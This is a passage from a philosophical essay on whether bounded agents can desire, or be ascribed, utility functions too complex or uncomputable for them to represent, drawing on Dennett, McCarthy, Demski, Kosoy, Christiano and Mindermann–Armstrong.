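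Cummins goes further and denies that the program believes it should deploy its queen early, even if it contains the instruction "if it is early in the game, deploy the queen". He argues that the program executes this rule without representing it, much as a rubber band executes the rule "if pulled, then stretch". To count as a belief, a representation must exist in the running system, serve as a premise in its reasoning and be open to correction by evidence.

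This distinction, applied to goals, gives Benthall a better answer to his "Achilles heel" than the one he offered. The heating AI that averages three people's preferred temperatures may represent the three temperatures and their average, but if averaging is just something its program does, it does not represent averaging as a goal. This answer has a serious drawback. Programmers often write a utility function into a planner's code in the same way, and on this account the planner would not desire what it was built to maximise.

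### Which ascriptions are legitimate?

If desires depend on interpretation, something must separate good interpretations from bad ones. Donald Davidson imagined meeting a being with an unfamiliar language and trying to make sense of its words and actions together. In "Radical Interpretation" (1974), David Lewis similarly asked what a man called Karl believes and wants, and what his words mean, given all the physical facts about him. Lewis required that the beliefs and desires we ascribe to Karl give him good reasons for what he does, and that a person with Karl's history could reasonably be expected to have them. The second requirement rules out many of the rival utility functions that fit an agent's behaviour equally well.

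Davidson and Dennett both accept that several interpretations of an agent's behaviour may remain, and that there may then be no fact about which is right. On their view, an agent whose behaviour fits two goals equally well has no definite desire for either.

In "Real Patterns" (1991), Dennett added that a pattern exists in some data if the data can be described more briefly than by listing it in full. By this test, a utility function can be too complex even to be an empirical goal. An arbitrary ranking of a million outcomes takes about 19.5 million bits to state, and a choice between two options takes one bit to record. An agent that made one such choice every minute, sixteen hours a day, would need about 55 years to produce a record as long as the ranking. Until then, a list of the agent's choices would describe its behaviour more briefly than the ranking would. So Dennett can accept the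 positive half of Benthall's argument only for goals that are simpler than the behaviour they summarise.

John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, argues in *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979) that it is legitimate to ascribe a belief or a want to a machine when the ascription expresses the same information about the machine as it would about a person. He considers the ascription useful when it helps us understand the machine's structure, predict its behaviour, or repair or improve it. He adds that ascribing such states is perhaps never logically required, even for people.

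McCarthy then lists criteria for judging a set of ascriptions as a whole. The beliefs should include the obvious consequences of some of the others, be as consistent as possible, and change in reasonable ways, such as in response to observations. If some of the beliefs express goals, the machine should do what it believes will achieve them, and the more of its behaviour this accounts for, the better. A more economical set is also better, so we need not ascribe beliefs to a stone. McCarthy does not assume that the machine contains the sentences we use to describe it.

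McCarthy's simplest example is a thermostat, to which he ascribes three possible beliefs (the room is too cold, too hot or OK) and the goal that the room should be OK. He admits that this adds little to our understanding of a single thermostat. But the beliefs and the goal stay much the same across all possible thermostats, while the mechanisms for measuring temperature differ. McCarthy could say similar things about the lamp that switches on at dusk, which has no desires under Benthall's definition.

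McCarthy argues that such ascriptions can be useful even to someone with a complete listing of the program, because simulating it might be a billion times too slow and its current state may be hard to observe. When a time-sharing computer refuses to run a user's job, an engineer can ask whether the system believes that the user has exhausted his quota, and can often test this with little knowledge of its internal workings. All of McCarthy's reasons concern the limits of the person making the ascription, which is awkward for the positive half of Benthall's argument. If a utility function is too complex for the observer to write down or calculate with, ascribing it doesn't help anyone predict or repair anything, even if it fits the agent perfectly.

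McCarthy was more optimistic than Dennett or Davidson that interpretation has a single answer. He compared it to breaking a cipher, where nobody can prove that a solution is unique, but two different solutions almost never fit unless the message is very short. The comparison is less reassuring for utility functions, because more than one always fits the same behaviour. McCarthy's preference for economy would rule out most of them, and it would also rule out a complex function whenever a simpler one accounted for the same behaviour.

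### Preferences in economics

Economists have had much the same argument about preference. In "Mentalism versus Behaviourism in Economics" (2016), Franz Dietrich and Christian List define behaviourism as the view that preferences and beliefs are nothing but constructs that redescribe what people do. Behaviourism survives mainly in the theory of revealed preference, which derives preferences from choices. Mentalists hold that preferences are real states that explain choices, as electrons explain what physicists measure. Dietrich and List defend mentalism by arguing that scientists normally accept the unobserved things their best theories refer to, and they distinguish a preference from the evidence for it, which may be mostly choices. They also reject the more radical proposal that economists should explain behaviour by brain processes instead of mental states. So a mentalist need not suppose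 that a utility function is written somewhere in the brain.

Daniel Hausman's main argument against the behaviourists is that choices depend on beliefs as well as preferences. Romeo kills himself because he thinks Juliet is dead. Life with her was in fact available, but his choice does not reveal that he prefers death to it. Chisholm raised the same objection to behaviourist accounts of belief.

Johanna Thoma replies in "In Defence of Revealed Preference Theory" (2021) that Hausman's objection shows only that economists must describe the options as the agent sees them, which requires some assumptions about the agent's mind. Romeo, for example, saw his options as death and life without Juliet. Once economists have described the options this way, they can still treat his preference as a pattern in his choices.

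Thoma's concession matters for Benthall's argument because it brings the agent's limits back into a behavioural account of preference. If the options are the ones the agent can tell apart, then no choice can reveal a preference between two outcomes that look the same to it. A utility function that gives those outcomes different values draws a distinction that is not in the agent's preferences. So some utility functions are too fine-grained for an agent even if preferences are only patterns of choice. However, this limit depends on which outcomes the agent can tell apart, not on whether it has room to store the function. An agent that could tell a million outcomes apart might still lack the memory to rank them.

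### Values found inside choosers

Whether agents represent values at all is partly an empirical question. In "Neurons in the Orbitofrontal Cortex Encode Economic Value" (2006), Camillo Padoa-Schioppa and John Assad recorded from more than 900 neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex, a region behind the eyes, while two monkeys chose between different amounts of two juices. The choices gave an exchange rate between the juices. In one session, a monkey was roughly indifferent between one drop of the juice it preferred and four drops of the other. Some neurons fired in proportion to the value of one of the juices on offer, some in proportion to the value of the juice the monkey chose, and some according to which juice it chose. The activity did not depend on which side a juice appeared on or on the eye movement the monkey made to choose it.

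That is good evidence that monkeys represent value on a common scale, and do not just have habits of looking one way or the other. In a later experiment, Ballesta and colleagues (2020) altered monkeys' choices by electrically stimulating the same region, which makes it more likely that the signal helps produce the choice. A strict behaviourist could call all this the mechanism behind a disposition, but it is the kind of mechanism that representationalists expected.

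Mantas Mazeika and colleagues looked for something similar in language models in *Utility Engineering* (2025). They described 500 outcomes in words, asked each model many times which of two it preferred, and fitted a utility to every outcome, allowing for some noise. A single utility scale fitted the choices of larger models better than those of smaller ones. They then trained linear probes, simple formulas that predict a quantity from a network's internal activity. In larger models, the probes predicted an outcome's fitted utility well from the activity its description produced.

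There are two reasons for caution. First, the questions forced a choice, so a model with no settled preference still had to give an answer. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell found in another 2025 study that models' answers to surveys about values were unstable when the question format changed. Second, a successful probe shows only that the network contains information about the utilities. To show that the model uses that information when it chooses, one would have to change the network's activity and see whether the choices changed too, as the stimulation experiment did with monkeys.

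Even a signal that drives choice gives a number only for the few outcomes the agent is considering now, so it is not a stored utility function. A pocket calculator can display square roots without storing a table of them, and someone who saw only the display could not tell which method it used. Similarly, if a monkey's neuron fires faster for four drops of juice than for two, we learn little about how the monkey would value a warm place to sleep, or whether it assigns one any value before the choice comes up.

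The scale of the signal can also shift. Padoa-Schioppa and Assad reported in 2008 that the neurons' response to a given juice mostly did not depend on which other juice was on offer, as expected if each juice had a stable value. But Padoa-Schioppa found in 2009 that the neurons adapt to the range of values available. The same increase in value changes the firing rate more when the best offer in a session is small than when it is large. To recover a utility that can be compared across sessions, one would therefore need to know both the firing rate and the range to which the neurons had adapted.

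The agent must store whatever produces the signal. For a monkey, that might be memories of how a few juices taste and a way of scaling them by amount. For a language model, it is the whole set of weights that turns a description of an outcome into internal activity, and these weights also do many other things. Either agent could represent the value of each option as it comes up without ever representing the whole function. If that is enough for a desire, the limit on length applies to the procedure that computes the values, which may be far shorter than the table of values it could produce.

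## Can an agent want something it cannot compute?

Some utility functions cannot be computed by any program, however long. If an agent has to calculate with its desires, it seems that no agent could have such a utility function. Abram Demski (2020) argues in *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* that this conclusion rests on a mistake about what utilities are assigned to.

### Utilities of whole worlds

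Demski rejects a view he calls "reductive utility". On this view, an agent's beliefs are about which world is actual, where a world is a complete physical configuration of the universe. The agent's preferences are a computable utility function over these worlds.

The reason for requiring computability is that an agent has to use its utility function to make decisions. John Wentworth replied in a comment on the post that people routinely pursue aims they can't evaluate. A general can't calculate the probability of winning the war from everything he knows, but he can tell that some moves make victory more likely. Demski answered that such shortcuts may still depend on the utility function. The Go-playing program AlphaGo learns to estimate how good an unfinished position is, but it learns this from finished games, where it can determine who won. So one might still think that an agent must be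 able to compute its utility function at some point.

The physical part of the view makes ordinary desires look absurdly complex. If worlds are arrangements of quarks and a woman wants a beautiful garden, her utility function has to include a way of recognising beauty in such an arrangement. That might well be too long for a brain to hold, and Benthall's argument would then imply that she can't want one. It makes more sense to define her utility function over things she can think about. Vanessa Kosoy, Demski's most detailed critic, agrees with him on this. She holds that a utility function should apply to the universe as described in the agent's own concepts, such as "person", and that the agent can learn later how those concepts relate to physics. But she sees no good reason to give up computability.

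### Values of events

Demski's alternative comes from the philosopher Richard Jeffrey and the mathematician Ethan Bolker, who developed it in the 1960s. In the Jeffrey–Bolker framework, an agent assigns a probability and a value directly to events, such as "the train arrives late". Events can be combined using "and", "or" and "not". The framework doesn't need worlds, which would be events specific enough to settle everything. Its axioms even assume that the agent can always divide an event further.

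The values have to obey an averaging rule. If A and B cannot both happen, then

U(A or B) = [P(A) × U(A) + P(B) × U(B)] / [P(A) + P(B)].

Suppose a train has a 0.6 chance of arriving on time, which is worth 10 to a passenger, and a 0.2 chance of arriving late, which is worth 2. Otherwise the company cancels it. The value of "the train arrives" is then (0.6 × 10 + 0.2 × 2) / 0.8 = 8. The passenger could divide "late" into five minutes late and fifty minutes late, and their values, weighted by their probabilities, would have to average to 2.

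On the reductive view, the rule follows from the definition of an event's value as the average utility of the worlds in it. In the Jeffrey–Bolker framework, the rule constrains values the agent already has, and worlds need not have utilities. Demski finds it hard to believe that people have a utility function even approximately, but much easier to believe that they "have expectations on propositions".

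Alex Mennen objected that this doesn't match how people make decisions. When he considers an action, he asks what is likely to happen and, separately, how good that would be, whereas the framework gives him a single value for the action. He also pointed out that a person can have a function over outcomes without imagining every outcome, just as they can understand squaring without thinking of every number. He is right about the second point, so the number of worlds is not a serious problem for the reductive view, but the requirement of computability is harder to defend.

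### The button

Suppose an agent gets 10 if it ever presses a button and −10 if it never does. It can press the button on any day, and there are infinitely many days.

De Blanc (2009), in *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI*, explains what it means to compute a utility function on infinite sequences. A program reads longer and longer beginnings of the sequence and gives lower and upper bounds on its utility, which must converge to the true value. In the button example, utility is 10 if the agent ever presses the button and −10 if it never does. If the agent hasn't pressed it after a thousand days, the upper bound must still be 10 because the agent might press it tomorrow, and the lower bound must be −10 because it might never press it. In the history where it never does, the bounds stay 20 apart forever, so no program computes this function. The difficulty comes entirely from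 the endless future, since a program could read to the end if there were a deadline of a million days.

Now suppose the agent starts with a probability of 1/4 that it will never press the button, and a probability of (3/4) × 2^−t that it will first press it on day t. That gives 3/8 for the first day, 3/16 for the second, and so on. After n days without a press, the probability of never pressing is

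(1/4) / (1/4 + (3/4) × 2^−n) = 1 / (1 + 3 × 2^−n).

The expected utility is 10 minus 20 times this probability.

| Days without a press | Probability of never pressing | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 5 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 2 |
| 3 | 0.73 | −4.5 |
| 10 | 0.997 | −9.9 |

These values obey the averaging rule. At the start, pressing on the first day has probability 3/8 and value 10, and not pressing that day has probability 5/8 and value 2, so the weighted average is 5. The agent can also use these values to choose. It presses today because pressing is worth 10 and waiting is worth 2. Demski's example uses an even chance of never pressing but works the same way.

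Benthall counted running time as a kind of complexity. By that measure, this function is too complex for any agent, however large, because no amount of time is enough to evaluate the history in which the button is never pressed. But a very small agent can store the goal "press the button at some point" and choose correctly.

The commenter zulupineapple thought Demski had made the problem hard by describing the worlds badly. With only two outcomes, "pressed" and "never pressed", the utility function is trivial to compute. Demski replied that the agent can't observe whether it ever presses the button, only whether it has pressed it so far. One could add a digit at the start of each history to record whether a press ever comes, and read the utility off that digit, but then a 1 followed by endless zeros would describe no possible history.

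Both of them have a point. Preferring one of two outcomes takes no computation, but it may be impossible to find out which of them will happen. Another commenter, orthonormal, compared this to Go. Anyone who knows the rules can check who won a finished game, but even a player who knows she has a winning strategy may not be able to find the next move. Ordinary desires can be like this too. If a woman wants her family never to die out, nobody could confirm, after any finite time, that she had got what she wanted, but it would be strange to conclude that she doesn't want it.

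Zulupineapple also remarked that a real agent would run out of storage long before computability became a problem. Demski agreed that both frameworks become implausible for such an agent, insofar as they involve infinitely large representations. He still thinks events suit a real agent better than worlds do. The button example supports him, since the agent only has to consider pressing today, pressing later and never pressing.

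### When a random program presses the button

The agent's starting probabilities made the calculation easy, and Kosoy shows how it can fail with different ones. Suppose that on the first day someone chooses a computer program at random, tossing a fair coin for each bit. A machine then runs the program and presses the button on day n if the program halts after n steps. The agent can calculate the probability of a press on any given day. A program can read at most n bits in n steps, so the agent only has to try every possible string of n coin tosses and see which ones halt after n steps.

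The probability that the machine ever presses the button is the probability that a random program halts. This number is Chaitin's constant, Ω, and no program can compute it. Someone who knew its first twenty binary digits could run all programs side by side and add 2^−k to a running total whenever a program of k bits halted. Once the total reached the number given by those twenty digits, any program of twenty bits or fewer that was still running would never halt, because halting would push the total above Ω. So a program that computed every digit of Ω could determine whether any program halts, which Turing proved no program can do.

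The agent's expected utility is 10Ω − 10(1 − Ω), or 20Ω − 10, so no program can compute that either. If someone offers the agent a guaranteed 3 instead of the button's payoff, it should accept only if Ω is below 0.65, and no program could answer every offer of this kind correctly. The agent can keep raising its lower bound on Ω by running more programs for longer, but it has no general way to tell how far that bound is from Ω.

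In both versions the agent can calculate the probability of a first press on each day. In the first, it also started with the probability of never pressing, so it always knew how much probability was left for later days. In Kosoy's version, it would have to work this out by adding up infinitely many probabilities. The first agent therefore succeeded only because its prior already included the probability of never pressing, which is the hard part to compute. Demski's example doesn't answer Kosoy's question of how often a utility function is uncomputable while all the expectations the agent needs are computable.

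Demski can answer Kosoy's objection because, as he mentions in his exchange with zulupineapple, he would not require countable additivity. This is the rule that the probability of an event made up of infinitely many separate cases must equal the sum of their probabilities. He reasons that an agent can't enforce this rule because it can only ever check finitely many of its beliefs. Without the rule, the agent in Kosoy's example could set the probability that the button ever gets pressed to 1, which is consistent with every daily probability it can calculate. Its expected utility would then be 10, which is computable, but the true value is lower because some programs never halt. So Kosoy's objection succeeds only if the agent's expectations have to be accurate and not just consistent.

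A computable utility function doesn't guarantee usable expected utilities either. De Blanc considers agents whose utility depends on their perceptions and who give some probability to every computable environment. If the function is computable and has no upper bound, the expected utility of every policy is infinite or undefined, because in some environments the payoffs grow faster than the probabilities shrink. But if the utility of a sequence of perceptions is its Kolmogorov complexity, which no program can compute, every policy has a finite expected utility. A finite number can still be uncomputable, as Ω is, so this result does not answer Kosoy. But it shows that whether an agent can use a utility function depends on the agent's beliefs as well as on the function.

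### Betting on what one cannot yet prove

Sometimes a program could do the calculation but the agent doesn't have time to run it. Standard probability theory makes no allowance for this. Suppose the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. That fact follows from the truths of arithmetic, so the laws of probability require anyone who is certain that 1 + 1 = 2 to be equally certain of the digit, even if they have never worked it out. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) proposes a standard that a reasoner with limited time can meet.

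Garrabrant and colleagues describe a reasoner that gives a probability to every statement in a formal language and revises these probabilities each day, while a slow process of deduction proves theorems. Each probability works like a price in a market. A share in a statement pays a dollar if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. If the statement's probability is 50%, anyone can buy or sell shares in it for 50 cents. The reasoner is a logical inductor if, roughly, no trader with a limited tolerance for risk can make unlimited profits with a strategy that runs in polynomial time. The classic argument for the laws of probability is that someone who breaks them will accept a set of bets that is certain to lose. Garrabrant and colleagues require only that no efficient trader can exploit the reasoner.

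"Logical Induction" describes an algorithm that meets this standard and proves that it has many good properties. For example, if distant digits of π are hard to predict, the algorithm learns to assign a probability of about 10% to each one being a 7. If a program's outputs always fall in a certain range, the algorithm learns this, often long before it could have run the program on the inputs in question.

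Demski proposes that the agent treat utility as another quantity it is uncertain about in this way. The agent then doesn't need a utility function, only estimates that it keeps revising and that are not too easy to exploit.

The program for the iterated hash takes 38 million years to evaluate one outcome. If its values have no pattern that a fast program could find, a good reasoner would treat them like distant digits of π and expect about the same utility from every outcome. An agent with a week to decide could store the program and make sensible estimates of its values, but still have no reason to choose one outcome over another. Suppose instead that another function were equally slow to compute, but someone had proved that outcomes with more daylight always score higher. The agent could then choose more daylight without computing any utilities.

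Logical induction is of limited help to a real agent. Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". It uses resources inefficiently, and it doesn't make decisions, even about what to think about next. Its guarantees hold only in the long run, and the bounds on how long that takes are poor, so we can't use them to predict what an agent would believe after a week.

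Demski adds that a logical inductor might never reach the right answer about whether a program halts, or whether an agent will ever stop procrastinating. Suppose pressing the button on day t is worth 10 − 1/t, so waiting one more day is always slightly better, while never pressing is worth −10. The agent could wait forever, always believing that it would eventually press, and it would never be proved wrong. Someone who watched it for a million days would probably conclude that it didn't care about the button, even though it desires, in Benthall's sense, to press it.

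This version also illustrates another of Kosoy's objections, that an agent with such a utility function may have no best policy. Whatever day it plans to press, pressing a day later would be better. Demski suggests that the agent should aim for an imperfect policy with bounded losses. Pressing on day 100 falls only 0.01 short of the 10 that no policy can reach.

### Whatever she would choose after long reflection

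People sometimes want things they can specify only by describing how to find out what those things are. Christiano (2012), in *A formalization of indirect normativity*, tried to make a goal of this kind precise enough for a machine. "Indirect normativity" is Nick Bostrom's term for specifying a process that would find out what is good, rather than specifying the answer directly. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem*, a critical essay, outlines the proposal. The designer makes a mathematical model of a person's brain and specifies an environment in which the simulated person can spend centuries thinking about what is good. The utility function is whatever that person comes up with. The essay compares this to defining n as the number of primes below 2^(2^100), which is easy to define but very hard to calculate exactly.

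Christiano thought this was the first precise specification of a goal that would not obviously lead to terrible consequences if a machine pursued it without restriction, though he didn't think it would solve the problem of controlling AI.

Christiano's definition has to include a model of the person's brain, so it is far longer than the everyday phrase "whatever she would choose after long reflection," which only points to her. An agent that could store the definition would need no further information from the world to know which function it specifies. The agent would be uncertain only about the result of a fixed computation, as with a digit of π. The function can therefore be described in at most the length of the model plus some instructions, but working it out could take centuries of simulated thought.

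An agent that can't run the simulation can still predict some of its results. For instance, it can be confident that she wouldn't want it to burn down her house. In *Indirect decision theory*, an essay on Arbital, Christiano defines the value of a world by idealised reflection, then suggests defining the value of an action in the same way. He notes that possible worlds are vast, but actions are "close to home". The imagined reflection also needs to be only as wise as the agent that relies on it, because good consequences that the agent can't anticipate her liking can't affect its choice. Like Demski, Christiano replaces whole worlds with something the agent can think about.

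But such a description may not pick out a single function. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* points out that the result could depend on whose brain one models, at what age, in what environment and for how long. Even whether the simulated person should feel hunger is hard to decide. Hungry people tend to be less charitable, but someone who couldn't feel hunger might have less sympathy for people who are starving. Christiano's method can avoid vagueness by fixing all these details, but someone has to choose them. In *On the limits of idealized values*, Joe Carlsmith considers the broader view that you should value whatever an idealised version of you would value. He doubts that this can provide an authoritative standard, partly because of its indeterminacy.

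Reflection might also never finish. Demski imagines someone trying to reconcile the values of classical economics with those of a hippie who thinks in terms of good and bad energy. He suspects that this kind of philosophical work could go on forever, and that this is one reason human preferences might not be a computable function of worlds. Kosoy replies that people's preferences are only partly coherent and change over time. In her view, an AI would have to learn how they change, but a theory of rationality needn't explain it. If the reflection never settles, "whatever she would choose after long reflection" may not describe any function unless someone specifies when to stop.

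### The function or the description

If the phrase does pick out a function, an agent that holds the phrase might desire that function or something simpler. Two diners can get the same dish and want different things. Suppose one asks for whatever the chef recommends, which tonight is sea urchin, and the other came for the sea urchin. If the chef had recommended eel, the first would have wanted eel and the second would have been disappointed.

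An agent that stores its goal as "the ranking printed in that book" is like the first diner, because it would follow a different ranking if the book contained one. Its goal is a function of the book's contents and the outcome. A short program can compute this function by looking up the outcome in the book and returning its position. Holding the book's contents fixed gives a function of outcomes alone, which is far too long for the agent to store if the ranking is arbitrary. The agent desires the short function, but acts as if it desired the long one as long as it can read the book and nobody changes the book's contents.

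This supports the negative half of Benthall's argument with respect to length. The agent can describe the long function but still can't desire it. However, an agent can be guided by far more information than it can store, so this limit matters less than it seemed to.

Christiano's goal is harder for Benthall to exclude. Its definition includes the model of the brain, so it would specify the same function however the world changed. An agent that stored the definition might be surprised by the result, but there is no second function we could say it desired instead. Anyone who claims that the agent desires only "whatever this definition yields", and not the function itself, would need to explain why an agent that stores a table of utilities does desire its function, since a table is also one particular way of representing a function.

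The swift-derivation rule, which requires that an agent can quickly get utilities from a table, gives Benthall the result he wants for functions that take too long to compute, but it excludes too much. Taken strictly, it means that the woman doesn't want her family to survive forever, since nobody could derive the utility of an endless history in which it does. It may also exclude wanting to do what is right. According to *normative extrapolated volition*, people who ask what is right are asking, if they are asking anything meaningful, what their own way of making decisions would lead them to if they knew more and had time to consider more arguments. If that is correct, anyone who wants to do the right thing wants something they can describe but not fully evaluate.

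A weaker rule would require only that what the agent has stored, together with what it can find out, gives it reason to prefer some of its options to others. Under this rule, an agent can desire to press the button at some point, or to do whatever someone would approve of after long reflection. It can even desire a high score on the iterated hash if it has enough time to build faster computers, though not if it has only a week and no shortcut. So a function can be a desire even if it is uncomputable or slow to compute. But a one-megabyte agent still can't have an arbitrary ranking of a million outcomes as its desire if nobody has written the ranking down, because it can neither store the ranking nor look it up.

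## When does ascribing a utility function explain an agent's behaviour?

According to the positive half of Benthall's argument, an observer can ascribe to an agent a utility function that the agent could never store. Such ascriptions are easy to make because, for any agent that always acts the same way in the same circumstances, some simple utility function fits its behaviour perfectly, and so do countless functions that are too complex for it to store. A utility function explains the behaviour only if we learn more from it than from a record of what the agent does. Researchers have proposed several ways to test this.

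### A utility function for every policy

Suppose an agent's policy π is deterministic, so the agent always takes the same action after the same history. Let U be 1 for every history in which all the agent's actions agree with π, and 0 for all others. An agent that follows π gets 1 whatever its environment does, and no policy can get more, so π maximises U. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, used a construction like this to argue that calling an agent a utility maximiser does not by itself tell us what it will do.

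A program for U can consist of a program for π and a few lines that compare each action with the one π prescribes. So K(U) ≤ K(π) + c, where c is the length of those lines and is the same for every agent. Any deterministic agent therefore maximises a utility function that is at most slightly more complex than its policy.

π also maximises far more complex functions, because it is still the best policy if the other histories get any values below 1. Suppose an agent makes ten choices between left and right and always goes left. Of the 2^10 = 1,024 possible histories, 1,023 contain at least one right turn. If utilities are eight-bit numbers, each of these histories can have any of the 255 values below the maximum. The policy "always left" takes only a few bits to specify, but one such function takes 1,023 × log2(255), or about 8,180 bits, and, as with arbitrary rankings, almost none of these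 functions has a much shorter program.

These functions are not rescaled versions of each other. One might assign a much lower utility to a right turn at the third step than to one at the seventh, and another might do the opposite. The agent never turns right, so its behaviour gives no reason to prefer either function.

Benthall was therefore right that an agent can act as if it had a goal it can't represent, but this is true of every bounded agent, including both the bodhisattva and a lamp that switches on at dusk.

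Whether most of the utility functions that fit an agent are too complex for it to represent depends on how we weight them. If we weight them equally, nearly all are. Arbital's *Random utility function* describes weighting each function by 2^−K(U) instead. A typical function from the example then has a weight of about 2^−8,000, and an observer who used these weights to draw at random from the functions that fit would almost certainly draw a short one.

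An observer has even more freedom if the agent's beliefs are also open to interpretation. In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024) consider a theorist who ascribes to a system a belief about its environment and an event that counts as success. The ascription is permissible if the system's behaviour maximises the probability, in that supposed environment, that success happens at least once. They prove that every system has a permissible ascription, though it may be trivial, such as one where success does not depend on what the system does. The theorist can find an ascription that makes the system's actual behaviour the single best policy only if the system is deterministic.

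The theorist can also maintain such an ascription as the system learns, but may have to ascribe strange beliefs to it. The system has to update on everything it observes and also on not having succeeded yet, even if it has already succeeded without noticing. This makes sense because nothing it does after succeeding can affect whether it succeeds at least once, so it can plan as if it had not yet succeeded. This way of updating sometimes fails for systems with limited memory. In *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022), Martin Biehl and Nathaniel Virgo use a related test of whether a system's physical dynamics are consistent with its having beliefs and goals and acting rationally on them.

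### Charging for the goal

Dennett's test for a real pattern favours goals that take fewer bits to describe than the behaviour they summarise. For example, someone watching a robot leave a maze of 10,000 squares could list which of four moves it makes in each square, using up to 20,000 bits. Given a map of the maze, "it is trying to reach the exit" takes far fewer. The same words also cover a larger maze, whereas the list would need an entry for every new square.

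Kosoy has turned this idea into a measure of "goal-directed intelligence". A policy π scores at least g if there are a prior ζ and a utility function U such that, for every policy π′ whose expected utility is at least as high as that of π,

C(π′) ≥ D(ζ0||ζ) + C(U) + g.

The observer ascribes to the agent a utility function U and a prior ζ, which is a set of beliefs about the environment. Both expected utilities are calculated using ζ. C measures complexity. The Kullback–Leibler divergence D(ζ0||ζ) measures how far ζ departs from ζ0, a fixed reference prior that gives simpler environments more probability. D is never negative, and it is large for beliefs that an observer has tailored to the behaviour, such as the belief that doing anything else would lead to catastrophe. So π scores g if every policy that achieves the goal at least as well is at least g more complex than the goal and the beliefs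 together.

The policy π does as well as itself, so the condition has to hold when π′ = π. This gives C(π) ≥ D(ζ0||ζ) + C(U) + g, and therefore

g ≤ C(π) − C(U) − D(ζ0||ζ).

If U is more complex than the agent's policy π, the right-hand side is negative, so U cannot have a positive score. For the agent that always goes left, nearly all the 8,180-bit functions score below −8,000. The function that gives 1 for following π and 0 otherwise scores about zero at best, because a short program can recover π from it.

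This result is a serious problem for the positive half of Benthall's argument. The contents of an agent's memory, together with a description of its hardware, are enough to specify its policy. A function much too long for the agent to store is therefore more complex than its policy, and by Kosoy's measure it explains nothing about the agent, however well it fits. A function that is only slow to compute is penalised less, because C counts the logarithm of running time. Iterating a hash 2^80 times adds only about 80 units of log-time to a function's complexity.

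Kosoy defines C as the length of a program plus penalties for the memory it uses and for the logarithm of its running time, including any work it does before the agent starts to act. If C measured only length, no agent could score much above zero, because a short program could state the goal and the beliefs, then search every possible plan for the best one. The best policy would therefore be only slightly longer than the goal and beliefs.

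Suppose a hundred locks each open to a different 80-bit code, and a 1,000-bit rule can test any code on any lock. An agent that has stored all the codes has a policy of about 8,000 bits. The goal of opening every lock, together with correct beliefs about the locks, takes only about 1,000 bits. If no shortcut exists, a rival that stored only the rule would need up to 100 × 2^80 attempts, or about 2^87. If running time added nothing to complexity, the rival would be hardly more complex than the goal, and the agent would score about zero. If each doubling of running time adds one bit, the agent scores about 87, and if it adds 50 bits, about 4,300. Above about 81 bits per doubling, storing the codes adds less complexity than searching for them, and the score stays at about 7,000.

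A clever agent can be much more complex than its goal, but its score depends on how heavily computation is weighted and on the simplest policy that does equally well. If the same code opened all hundred locks, an agent that stored a hundred copies of it would get no credit for the extra ninety-nine.

Kosoy originally wrote that the definition made no sense without a penalty for computation, but later withdrew this claim. The Solomonoff prior, a standard mixture of all computable environments that favours short programs, is uncomputable, so no program can carry out the exhaustive search with it. The definition therefore also works with K in place of C when ζ0 is this prior.

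Kosoy also conjectures that a policy with a high score is unlikely to arise by chance, and that a policy with a high enough score has an almost definite goal. The second conjecture means that if two utility functions both give a policy such a score, the best policy for one is nearly the best for the other. Kosoy later said she thought her formal version of this conjecture was false, though a different version might be true. Until someone proves a version of it, a high score shows that some simple goal explains the behaviour, but not that only one does.

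### Preferences or mistakes?

Kosoy's measure works best for agents that are good at getting what they want. The essay *Goal-directedness* gives the example of a wasp caught in a trap baited with sugar water. The hypothesis that the wasp wanted to end up in the trap predicts where it went better than the hypothesis that it wanted sugar, but we have good reason to think wasps do not want to be trapped. Similarly, if a chess player loses most of its games to a stronger opponent, the hypothesis that it is trying to lose may fit its results better than the hypothesis that it is trying to win.

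The essay suggests adding the agent's limits to the explanation. For a chess program, these might include how many positions it can examine before each move. An agent may also be unable to tell some things apart. Suppose sweet berries are worth 2 to an animal and poisonous ones −100, and it can't distinguish them. If one berry plant in fifty is poisonous, the average value of a berry is 0.98 × 2 − 0.02 × 100 = −0.04, so the animal should avoid them all. An observer who can see the difference might think the animal dislikes sweet berries.

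When an explanation includes both a goal and limits, the observer has to decide which of them accounts for each action. Mindermann and Armstrong, in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018), show that a preference for simple explanations can't settle this. They describe a person by a reward function R, which gives a number to each action in each situation, and a planner p, which includes all the person's reasoning, biases and errors and turns any reward function into a policy. A pair (p, R) is compatible with the person's policy π if p(R) = π. Any reward function is compatible with any policy, because one possible planner ignores its input and always produces π.

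They then assume that the observer already knows the whole policy, so further observation can't help, and prefers the pair with the lowest Kolmogorov complexity. Three absurd pairs come out close to the minimum:

- a planner that produces π whatever the reward, with a reward that is always 0
- a planner that always takes the action with the highest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for doing what π does and 0 for anything else
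- a planner that always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, with a reward of −1 for doing what π does and 0 for anything else

A short program can build each of these from π, and any compatible pair contains enough information to produce π. So each of the three is at most slightly more complex than the simplest compatible pair. This result assumes a programming language in which operations like these are short. The assumption is needed because one could design a language that represents the right answer with a single symbol.

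Even if an observer found a sensible pair of planner and reward function, a pair with the opposite preferences would fit the agent's behaviour equally well. For any planner p, let −p be the planner that responds to each reward function as p would respond to its negative, so that (−p)(R) = p(−R). Then (−p)(−R) = p(−(−R)) = p(R) = π. Describing the new pair takes only two extra minus signs. For example, someone who tries to win at chess and plays badly makes the same moves in every possible game as someone who tries to lose and is equally bad at it.

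This matters for a machine that infers what people want and then acts on it. Mindermann and Armstrong apply an earlier theorem to show that if nothing is known about the planner, then for any choice the machine makes, there is a reward function that fits the person's behaviour and makes that choice at least half as bad as the worst possible mistake.

Mindermann and Armstrong also conjecture that any sensible pair is considerably more complex than the absurd ones. A sensible pair must include the size of each bias. For example, irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine, and the planner would have to reproduce that difference. They add that people from different cultures explain the same behaviour differently, and that nobody has found a simple method for separating a person's preferences from their errors. The failure to find such a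 method is weak evidence, since the simplest programs are often hard to find.

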